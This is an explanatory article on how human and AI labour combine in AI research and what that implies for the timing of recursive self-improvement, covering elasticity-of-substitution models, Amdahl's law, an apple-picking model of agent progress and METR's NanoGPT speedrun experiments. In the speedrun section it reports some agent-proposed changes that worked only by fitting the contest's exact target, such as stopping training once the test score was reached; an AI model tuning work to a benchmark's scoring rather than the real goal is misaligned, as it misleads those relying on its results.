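# Human–AI complementarity in AI research and the timing of recursive self-improvement

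## What complementarity and crossover mean

People and AI systems now work together on AI research, meaning research that makes AI systems better. Engineers at AI companies give goals to coding agents, which are programs that write and run software on their own, and then check the results. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that by May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its own codebase. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust.

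Human–AI complementarity is the degree to which humans and AI make each other's work more valuable. It affects jobs and output in most fields, and in AI research it also affects how fast AI develops, because the research produces AI systems that are better at doing research. If some steps need people, those steps may slow the whole process.

Claims about complementarity and crossover depend on comparing three quantities: the progress people would make without AI, the progress AI would make without people, and the progress they make together. Only the last can be observed, since no company is going to send its staff away or switch off its AI systems as an experiment. The other two have to be estimated, and much of the disagreement starts with those estimates.

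### Complements, substitutes and σ

Economists call two inputs complements when each is worth more if the other is available. Tractors and drivers are complements because a tractor needs a driver, so a tenth tractor adds little to a farm with three drivers. Tractors and plough horses are substitutes. Either can pull the plough, and a farm with plenty of one can manage without the other.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that goes with a 1% change in the ratio of their marginal products (what one more unit of each would add), with output held constant.

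Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the idea to AI research. One input is L, the number of human researchers. The other is effective compute, X: the AI research labour that a developer's chips can supply, counted in researcher-equivalents. Research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α. If the developer allocates the work well, AI labour goes to the tasks it can do and people go to the rest, and the resulting research capacity R is

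$$R = \left[\alpha\left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

This is the constant-elasticity formula for two inputs, where ρ (rho) is 1 − 1/σ. It applies while AI labour is plentiful enough in the automated tasks that people add more by working on the other tasks, that is, while α is no greater than X/(L + X). When α is larger, people move back into the automated tasks and R is L + X.

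The formula is easier to read as an average. Each task that AI can do gets X/α units of AI labour, each remaining task gets L/(1 − α) people, and σ determines how much the lower of those two numbers limits the result. At σ = 0 the result equals the lower number, so extra AI labour adds nothing once people are the scarce input. Between 0 and 1, extra AI labour helps, but only up to a ceiling set by the scarce input. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and each 1% of extra AI labour raises R by α%, but research still stops without people because nobody does the remaining tasks. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for having none of the other.

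A hypothetical laboratory illustrates how much depends on σ. It has 100 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 10,000, and AI can do half of the tasks. The figures below come from the formula, using its limits at σ = 0 and σ = 1.

| σ | People alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 396 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 5,000 | 6,050 |

In every row, AI labour outnumbers people a hundred to one. Adding this labour doubles research capacity at one end of the table and increases it sixtyfold at the other.

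Tadepalli keeps σ between 0 and 1. His model treats people and AI as perfect substitutes within any task that AI can do, so the complementarity comes entirely from the tasks AI cannot yet do. He models tasks because, if research labour simply added up, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. Most readers will probably agree, but the example does not give a value for σ. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone yet knows the form of the combined function, because it depends on how people and AI systems differ and on how much extra intelligence is worth in research.

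### Three events that pass for "AI overtaking humans"

AI-alone parity is the point at which AI without people makes progress as fast as people without AI. Ajeya Cotra's *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, defines "parity" as the first moment when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people. The two definitions coincide because both compare people working without AI to AI working without people. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a version that is easier to picture, in which parity arrives when a company would do better to fire everyone working in the field than to go back to the AI of 2020.

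The philosopher Nick Bostrom described something else in *Superintelligence* (2014). His "crossover" is the point after which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" and no longer by "work performed upon it by others". The economist Robin Hanson, who quotes the passage on his blog Overcoming Bias, notes that Bostrom pictures one project building one machine. For Bostrom's definition to apply to a present-day AI company, "the system" has to mean the whole succession of models, each of which helps build the next.

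The word "mainly" is harder to interpret, because credit for joint work does not divide neatly. Cotra gives farming as an example. She estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% without machines and by 100% without people, so the two losses add up to far more than the whole harvest. In the invented laboratory at σ = 0.5, switching off the AI would cut research capacity by about 75%, which makes AI look like the main driver. But 1% more AI labour would raise capacity by only about 0.01%, compared with almost 1% for 1% more people. A claim that AI research has passed Bostrom's crossover therefore means little unless its author says how to divide the credit.

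Human redundancy is the point at which removing people would slow the research only a little. In her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if dismissing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would reduce its rate of technical progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She calls this threshold "pretty arbitrary", and Redwood Research uses about 5% for the same idea.

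The test concerns progress, which may respond weakly to effort because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. If progress rises with the square root of research capacity, a 25% slowdown corresponds to a 44% loss of capacity. People could therefore be doing a large part of the useful work and still count as redundant.

Human staff may still be working after the test is passed. Cotra imagines people setting broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, for teams of thousands of agents. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "R&D automatability", when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, from actual automation, which regulation or slow adoption could hold back.

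AI-alone parity can come well before redundancy. Suppose people alone and AI alone would each score 100, and together they score 400. AI has reached parity, but removing the people would still cut research capacity by three quarters. Once AI speeds people up by a third or more, though, any system that passes the 25% test for redundancy has also reached parity.

Cotra adds a milestone at each end. "Adequacy" is the first time that AI alone makes any progress. In April 2026 she thought AI research had probably not reached it and that agents working alone would get stuck within weeks, though she was not sure. She also pointed out that nobody would bother to hand the research over to AI that could only just manage it. "Supremacy" is the point at which removing people would raise output. Chess has already reached it, since a person paired with a chess program can draw against another program only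 by deferring to their own program on every move.

AI research is not yet like chess, even where AI beats people outright. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast on average. That result is superhuman, but Anthropic had chosen the goal, the measure of success and the correctness checks, and Favaro and Clark report that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals.

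The result establishes that AI is better than a person at one kind of work. It doesn't establish whether AI alone would outdo people alone across all the work. It is even weaker evidence about how AI alone would compare with a team of people and AI, since the team has the same AI and can give it the tasks it does best. AI alone can match the team only if people add almost nothing anywhere, including when choosing what to speed up.

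### Recursive self-improvement and self-sustaining acceleration

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI improving AI, but people have used it to mean very different things. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) traces the vocabulary back to I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1965 and finds that, unlike "recursive self-improvement", most of the terms coined since then were used only by the people who coined them.

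In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe how people currently use the term "recursive self-improvement". Some apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth with no people involved. Favaro and Clark use it in the last sense, to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and they write that AI is "not there yet". Clark has since distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the gains compound.

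Recursive self-improvement is already under way in the loose sense that AI helps to build better AI. AlphaEvolve, which pairs a language model's proposals with automated testing, has improved computing infrastructure of the kind that AI development uses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites this case but warns against reading too much into it. The claim that AI assists research is separate from the claims that better AI strengthens this assistance and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence of assistance is not enough to establish the last of these.

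Self-sustaining acceleration is a narrower idea. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the condition in which AI systems are sufficient to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. According to estimates they collect, total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If progress speeds up at a company growing this fast, the added staff and chips may be the cause.

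Authors also differ on how long the acceleration must last. Cunningham and colleagues accept one that later hits a bottleneck, while Tadepalli requires the growth rate to keep rising in the long run and calls this outcome a "software-driven intelligence explosion".

Research can be fully automated without self-sustaining acceleration, though Good's argument more or less treated the two as one event. Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of its efficiency doubles the automated workforce. If ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, it also takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even though research is fully automated. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work, it takes three quarters as long as the last, and progress accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026)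 argues more generally that self-amplifying improvement begins where the gain in research productivity outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress, whatever level of intelligence the AI has reached.

Progress can also accelerate without full automation, at least in theory. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the research always needs people. Progress can still keep speeding up with the same number of researchers and chips if the human-only share shrinks fast enough and AI labour becomes more efficient fast enough. This result assumes that the human-only share keeps shrinking towards zero. If AI can never do some tasks, a fixed number of people will eventually hold back the rest of the research.

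Three measures are often used to help judge whether any of this is happening. The time horizon, which METR estimates, is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on dozens of benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. On one simple yardstick that Cunningham and colleagues use, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years.

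All three have been rising while people remained part of the work, so the need for people has not prevented rapid progress. It is harder to say whether that need delays a self-sustaining acceleration, and by how much.

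## How the tasks AI cannot do limit the speed of research

The simplest way to estimate how much a human step can hold back research comes from computing. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share α of the work runs s times as fast as before and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

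$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha/s}$$

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI takes over half of the work. If AI is ten times as fast as the people it replaces, the project takes 55 days. Even if AI does its half instantly, the project takes 50 days, because people still need that long for the other half. Automating half of the work can therefore at most double the speed, and automating 90% can raise it at most tenfold.

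Amdahl's law treats research as one job with a fixed mix of tasks. A research organisation can change the mix, for example by running many more experiments for each new idea once experiments become easier to run. How much that helps depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

### Weak links in the production of ideas

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) starts from William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slower productivity growth, including many services, take up more of it. Economic growth then depends more and more on work that is essential and hard to improve.

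Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. Machines have taken over typing, much data analysis and genome sequencing, but a project also needs tasks that machines can't do. In their model, finding new ideas requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1. Economists call the slow tasks "weak links".

If machines take over some extra tasks and automation then stops, research gets a one-time boost. Provided that ideas get harder to find, its long-run growth rate doesn't change, because it again depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. If machines instead take over 10% of the remaining human tasks every year, a constant staff can put about 11% more people on each remaining task every year, so research effort keeps growing without any hiring. The human tasks still limit the speed of research, but less each year.

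### The ceiling on research capacity

Tadepalli applies this structure to AI research, with AI labour in the place of machines. Rewritten in terms of σ, his formula for research capacity is

$$R=\left[\alpha^{1/\sigma}X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

As before, L stands for people, X for AI labour and α for the automated share. The formula holds up to the threshold α* = X/(L + X), where capacity reaches its maximum of L + X.

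To find the ceiling, let AI labour grow without limit. With σ below 1, the exponent on X is negative, so the AI term shrinks towards zero and only the human term is left. Capacity then approaches

$$\bar R = L(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

No amount of AI labour can take research past this level while α stays the same. The ceiling is the product of the number of researchers and two multipliers:

$$\bar R = L\times\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\times\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

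The multiplier 1/(1−α) comes from people moving from the automated tasks to the others. When AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The last multiplier reflects flexibility in the mix of work, since a large amount of AI labour on the automated tasks partly makes up for having less human labour. At σ = 0 the mix is fixed, so the ceiling is the same as under Amdahl's law, and research speed can at most double when AI does half of the tasks.

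In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats Amdahl's law as a case of σ = 0.5, because the law takes a harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts. This is consistent with the previous account once we track where people work. At σ = 0.5, automating half of the work can at most double research capacity if everyone stays at their old tasks. If the people whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks, the limit is four times the original capacity.

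The table gives results, to two significant figures, for a hypothetical developer with 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 9,000, using Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ. The amounts per task are scaled so that 1,000 people spread evenly over all the research count as 1,000 on each task.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour per automated task | People per remaining task | Research capacity | Ceiling |
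|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45,000 | 1,250 | 1,700 | 1,800 |
| 50% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 4,200 | 5,900 |
| 80% | 11,250 | 5,000 | 9,200 | 62,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 370,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, a tenfold larger workforce gives this developer about 4.2 times the capacity of its human staff. Increasing the AI labour another tenfold, to 90,000 researcher-equivalents, would help only a little, raising capacity from about 4,200 to about 5,400. If AI could do 60% of the tasks, the original 9,000 would raise capacity to about 5,700.

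The developer reaches the threshold when AI can do 90% of the tasks. Each automated task then gets as much labour as each human task, and capacity equals the whole workforce of 10,000. Extending AI to 95% of the tasks would not raise capacity further. About 500 people would move back into work that AI can do, because AI labour would be spread too thinly to cover it alone. Aghion and colleagues had likewise found that automation by machines raises output only while each automated task gets more machine input than each remaining task gets labour.

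The threshold rises as AI labour grows, so human labour can become a bottleneck again for a developer that had passed the threshold earlier. With 99,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labour, the threshold in the example would be 99%. A developer whose AI could still do only 90% of the tasks would have a capacity of about 68,000, compared with a total workforce of 100,000.

Without the 1,000 researchers, capacity would be zero in every row of the table. In this model, AI-alone parity therefore comes only when AI can do every necessary task, even if people have long been a small fraction of the workforce. The evidence on real agents doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because agents working alone make some progress before they stall.

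### How tight the bottleneck is

The numbers in the example depend on σ, and Tadepalli says no one has estimated σ between AI labour and human researchers. He borrows 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation across the whole economy. GATE's range is 0.17 to 0.83, and the evidence for such values is about how machines and workers substitute for each other in general.

When AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling in the example rises from about 2,300 at the bottom of that range of σ to 59,000 at the top. With 9,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labour, capacity varies much less, from about 2,300 to 5,300. Uncertainty about σ therefore matters most for forecasts in which AI labour becomes extremely abundant. For a developer with nine AI researchers per person, the share of tasks that AI can do matters more than σ.

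The best direct evidence on substitution between research tasks comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They examined how team results varied with what each member contributed in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their estimates of σ were below 1 in every field and near 0.5 in the median field, which supports the idea that a weak contribution holds back a research team. The study doesn't measure what happens when the strong contributions come from machines, whose strengths and weaknesses may differ from those of human colleagues.

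Jones also calculates how much more progress a fixed research budget could buy with better AI. His ceiling on that progress has the same exponent as Tadepalli's, but uses shares of spending instead of shares of tasks. In his main example, σ is 0.5, and machines of all kinds do half the tasks and take a third of the budget.

If machines became infinitely productive at the research tasks they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. If AI did half of those tasks, and microscopes, particle accelerators and other equipment did the rest, infinitely productive AI would speed up progress by 44%. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of the human tasks, progress could be four times as fast, and if they took over 90%, it could be 225 times as fast.

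Automating more tasks without making AI better at them also has a limited effect. Jones's starting numbers imply that machines are four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they do. Extending machines to every human task with the same advantage would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25, exactly as much as making them infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. Large accelerations need AI that can do a broad range of tasks at a much lower cost than people.

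These multiples don't transfer directly to AI companies. Jones takes his one-third share from research in general, while Tadepalli cites an estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending in AI. Jones expects AI to help most in fields where nearly all the work is cognitive, such as mathematics and software design, and much less where experiments dominate. AI research combines the two, because much of it is writing code but testing a promising change to a model still requires a training run.

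The need to run experiments can limit progress even if AI does all of the thinking. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute and data as possible bottlenecks alongside human labour. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his model, so his ceiling applies only to research labour, and actual progress may have a lower ceiling.

Both Joneses also argue from experience, using the example of matrix inversion, a standard step in statistical work. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Benjamin Jones writes that his computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate. He concludes that σ must be low.

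The example is weaker evidence for a low σ than it appears. Aghion and colleagues estimate that computers became about 100 billion times as fast after the Second World War. If calculation made up 1% of research, that speed-up would raise research capacity by less than 30% even at σ = 1. Slow progress could therefore mean that calculation was always a small part of research. The example still shows that a very large advance on one task can have a modest effect on a whole field, which is a reason to be cautious about impressive results on single research tasks.

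Charles Jones is mainly concerned with economic growth. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects only a modest addition to growth in the medium term. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that in a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, output is about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

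Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth are poor evidence about the speed of AI research, because the economy has further bottlenecks. Discoveries still have to pass through factories, hospitals, supply chains and other slow sectors. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", in which weak links slow research in each field and the slowest fields then hold back the economy as a whole. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal while output growth barely changed.

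### When the list of tasks changes

The ceiling depends on the list of tasks staying fixed, but research may create new tasks as AI takes over existing ones. Aghion and colleagues discuss a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which people invent new tasks while machines take over old ones, so the automated share of the economy can stay constant. Benjamin Jones cites particle physics as a similar case, an example raised by the economist Bronwyn Hall. Computing transformed key parts of the field, but people still perform a high share of the important tasks.

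Checking AI's work is a likely new task for people. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the original research, leaving people with 20%, but checking doubles their workload. People would then do a third of the new total, rather than a fifth. Jones expects teams to add verification where mistakes have serious consequences, and he thinks AI that can reliably check itself may be critical for using AI more widely.

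Tadepalli's ceiling also depends on people switching tasks without becoming less productive. In his model, an engineer who no longer writes code is immediately as good at choosing research directions as at coding. In the 1,000-researcher example with half of the tasks automated, capacity would be about 2,400 if nobody could change tasks, compared with 4,200 if people could move freely. Most organisations probably fall somewhere in between, because some engineers will make good research leads but there is little reason to expect that all of them will.

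The formula leaves out the time spent coordinating the two workforces. Someone has to write instructions for the AI researchers, combine their results and notice when two teams have solved the same problem. If this took up a fifth of the human researchers' time, capacity in the example would fall from 4,200 to about 3,500. If AI could do it instead, using a fifth of the AI labour, capacity would fall only to about 4,000.

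Duplicated work reduces the gain in speed further. If the rate of progress rises with the square root of capacity, increasing capacity from 1,000 to 4,200 roughly doubles that rate.

Developers can sometimes avoid a step that AI can't perform. Suppose a person reads the output of every experiment and decides whether it succeeded. The developer could have that person define an automatic score once, then let AI run thousands of experiments against it. AlphaEvolve relies on automated tests in this way. In the task model, this raises the automated share of tasks even though AI is no better at judging results. But a badly chosen score would misdirect every experiment that relies on it.

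AI that was better than people at one task could also change how much of each input research needs. If it chose research directions unusually well, a developer would need fewer experiments and less human work for each advance. Tadepalli's model counts better choices only as extra labour on the task of choosing, so, as he acknowledges, it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about research. The model may therefore overstate how much the need for human work limits research.

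The ceiling depends most on the assumption that AI can do each task either fully or not at all. Aghion and colleagues call their version of this assumption "stark". They mention an alternative in which people and machines both contribute to every task, and automation gives machines more weight.

Under that alternative the ceiling can disappear. Suppose that doubling the AI labour on a human task raises its output by about 7%, with the number of people unchanged. Adding AI labour could then raise the output of every task without limit, but progress would be very slow, because doubling the output of those tasks would take about a thousand times as much AI labour. A strict ceiling can still be a good approximation in practice if AI contributes little to the hardest tasks.

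More generally, research labour depends on how many people a developer has, how many AI researchers it can run and how good those AI researchers are. If they are good enough to replace people at everything, their numbers simply add to the human workforce. For AI that falls short of this, nobody knows the right formula. One simple candidate is σ = 1, with the weight on AI labour rising as AI gets better:

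$$R=\left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

With half of the tasks automated, this gives the developer in the example a capacity of 6,000. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is harder to meet when α is small, because AI labour then adds less to research.

A developer could test which formula is more accurate by running the same AI model on many more chips while keeping the same staff. In the example, ten times as much AI labour would raise research capacity by about 29% if σ = 0.61 and more than triple it if σ = 1.

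## Why AI agents gain quickly, then stall

The task model can't explain how some agents, with no human help beyond a goal and a way to score attempts, have already improved algorithms that skilled people had been refining for months. But AI companies still employ researchers, and they would hardly need to if each extra copy of an agent did the work of an extra person.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) accounts for both the quick gains and the stall by assuming that some improvements are harder to find than others. It treats the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones. A person is slower but can reach them all. Once the robot has picked the low apples, running it longer or adding a second robot yields almost nothing.

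Each easy improvement is complete on its own, so an agent that finds one has made progress by itself. How far the agent can go depends on how many are left.

### The apple-picking equation

The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H-r_A x_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here λ is the share of improvements that agents can find, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find improvements. The first term covers the easy improvements, which both people and agents are looking for. The second covers the hard ones, which only people can find, so spending on agents doesn't change it.

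Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them at a rate of 5, while people can reach all of them at a rate of 1. After 0.1 units of spending, agents alone have found 16% of the improvements and people alone have found 10%. People catch up at about 0.44 units, when each has found 36%. By 1 unit, people have found 63% and agents have found just under their limit of 40%.

Running the agents a second time gains less than the first. If a developer has already spent 0.44 units on agents, spending another 0.44 on them gains 4 percentage points, while spending it on people would gain 23. Earlier human work doesn't affect the comparison this way, because people search the whole tree and thin out the easy and hard improvements equally. An agent will therefore look weaker on an algorithm that other agents have already worked on than on one that only people have worked on.

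A developer with money for both should spend on agents until an extra dollar finds no more that way than it would if spent on people. Agent spending reaches that point at

$$\bar{x}_A=\frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A-r_H)}{(1-\lambda)r_H}$$

In the example this is about 0.20 units. The developer allocates its budget to agents up to that amount and gives the rest to people. If λr_A is no greater than r_H, agents aren't worth using. The table compares this developer with one whose agents can reach 80% of the improvements.

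| Budget of 1 unit | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by agents alone | 40% | 79% |
| Found by people alone | 63% | 63% |
| Found by the best mix | 66% | 84% |
| Agent spending in the best mix | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Extra budget people alone would need to match the mix | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Spending at which people overtake agents | 0.44 | 1.6 |

Agents that can reach two fifths of all improvements are worth only 0.09 units of human work, because people would have found many of the easy improvements anyway. Agents with twice that reach are worth about nine times as much. A small benefit from today's agents is therefore weak evidence about the benefit from slightly better ones.

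Agent spending in the best mix also stays at 0.20 units however large the budget grows, so it would be only 2% of a budget of 10 units. For this reason, Cunningham (2026) warns in *Expenditure on Agents* against judging the value of agents by their share of spending. He argues that agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at any price, so there are few tasks on which a developer could usefully spend more.

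An analysis of METR's task data on Redwood Research's blog also suggests that agents are limited more by which tasks they can complete than by price. Among tasks that models complete, longer tasks cost no more relative to human labour than shorter ones do. With AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon still doubles about every three months. Looking only at completed tasks, however, leaves out cases where an agent spent a lot and failed.

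### Easy finds in practice

Cunningham and Shetty cite RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of AI research tasks, as an example. When agents and human experts each had two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents are now old, so the result is useful for comparing how the two groups' scores rise with time, but not for estimating when experts would overtake current agents.

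Agents have since improved code that experts had already worked on. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had achieved a 23% speedup in a key program used to train its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model and keeps the changes that help. Over about two days the agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had missed them when tuning the code by hand. He called the gains real but not ground-breaking. Many were adjustments to numerical settings, and some were changes of random seed, which are unlikely to help when training a different model.

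Terence Tao has described a similar pattern in mathematics. He said AI has been good at going through the long list of open problems and "knocking off the easiest". In remarks that Cunningham and Shetty quoted in April 2026, he said AI had helped solve about fifty problems and about six hundred remained. He expected the next big advance in models to lead to a few more solutions.

People publicise the searches that succeed, so these cases don't show how often searches succeed. They also don't include the cost of matching the results with human labour. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, is more informative because it has a public history. METR (2026) classified the contest's first 77 records. In setting them, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between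 May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold speed-up.

Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR graded every record by how non-obvious its idea was, and rated all four of these shallow or moderate. Two of them cut the time by roughly 1% each. The deepest human contribution was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. It cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

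This comparison is too favorable to people, because most human records aren't like Muon. Shallow and moderate ideas together account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up. METR found that the four AI records looked much like recent human ones and cautioned that four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas. One of the AI systems noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

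### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon to measure the overtaking point directly. It is the budget at which people catch up with an agent, and beyond which they achieve more improvement for the same money. Measuring it requires a curve of improvement against spending for people and another for the agent, with the cost of the agent's experiments included in its spending.

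METR estimated the human curve for the speedrun partly by interviewing two of its most prolific contributors. They recalled spending about 142 hours, much of it on failed ideas, on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement. METR also used an AI model's estimates for the other records, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly stable as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

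That figure is probably too low because it excludes about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. METR puts everyone's work on the whole speedrun at only about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

For the agent curve, METR started six AI models from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their code, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did best, cutting the training time by about 1.5% and about 1%, respectively.

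Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up was wasteful. Greater thrift would have made little difference to the horizon. At $2,500 for each 1%, people would need about $3,750 to match everything Opus 4.8 found, so its horizon couldn't have been higher than that even with free experiments, unless it had used the savings to find more. The assumed cost of human progress matters far more:

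| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in that assumption moves Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, so the dollar figures are very rough. The $14,400 is also more than METR spent on any run, so it depends on the agent finding nothing further after $10,000. The runs give better evidence about the shape of the curve. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each further gain took much more money.

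The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two models' ideas and would have accepted roughly 70% of them. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected changes that worked only because they fitted this contest's exact target, such as stopping training as soon as a test result reached it. His favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, but he described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

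METR concludes that autonomous agents have so far had little effect on progress in the speedrun. But Record 78 already included some changes made by AI. Under the apple-picking model, this shortens an agent's horizon, so an agent starting from purely human work might have done better.

If agents stop falling behind as budgets grow, the curves no longer cross and the expenditure horizon is undefined. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would amount to AI-alone parity in Cotra's sense.

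### Later models

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents struggled to reimplement the speedrun's known records, even with detailed hints about how each improvement worked.

The largest public test of newer models is from August 2026. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, tested 18 models on a different track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time and mainly allows changes to the method of adjusting parameters. The agents had eight chips per run and no internet access. They started at 3,290 steps, and the best human claim, which the contest had not yet accepted, was 2,600. The table shows what share of that gap some of the models closed, based on step counts from the accompanying leaderboard, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

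| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 made half of its progress on the first day and needed more than a week for the other half, so its progress slowed but did not stop. Part of its lead comes from its longer run, since after 24 hours it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, and two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that stage. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising run of each model, so a typical run would probably do worse.

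These results show that an agent can recover most of a human lead by itself, at least on a problem with a clear score and quick tests. They don't give an expenditure horizon, because nobody has estimated what the human progress on this track cost. Agents recovered much less in a test by the company Intology, which Prime Intellect cites. With about 2.7 days on the speedrun, they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

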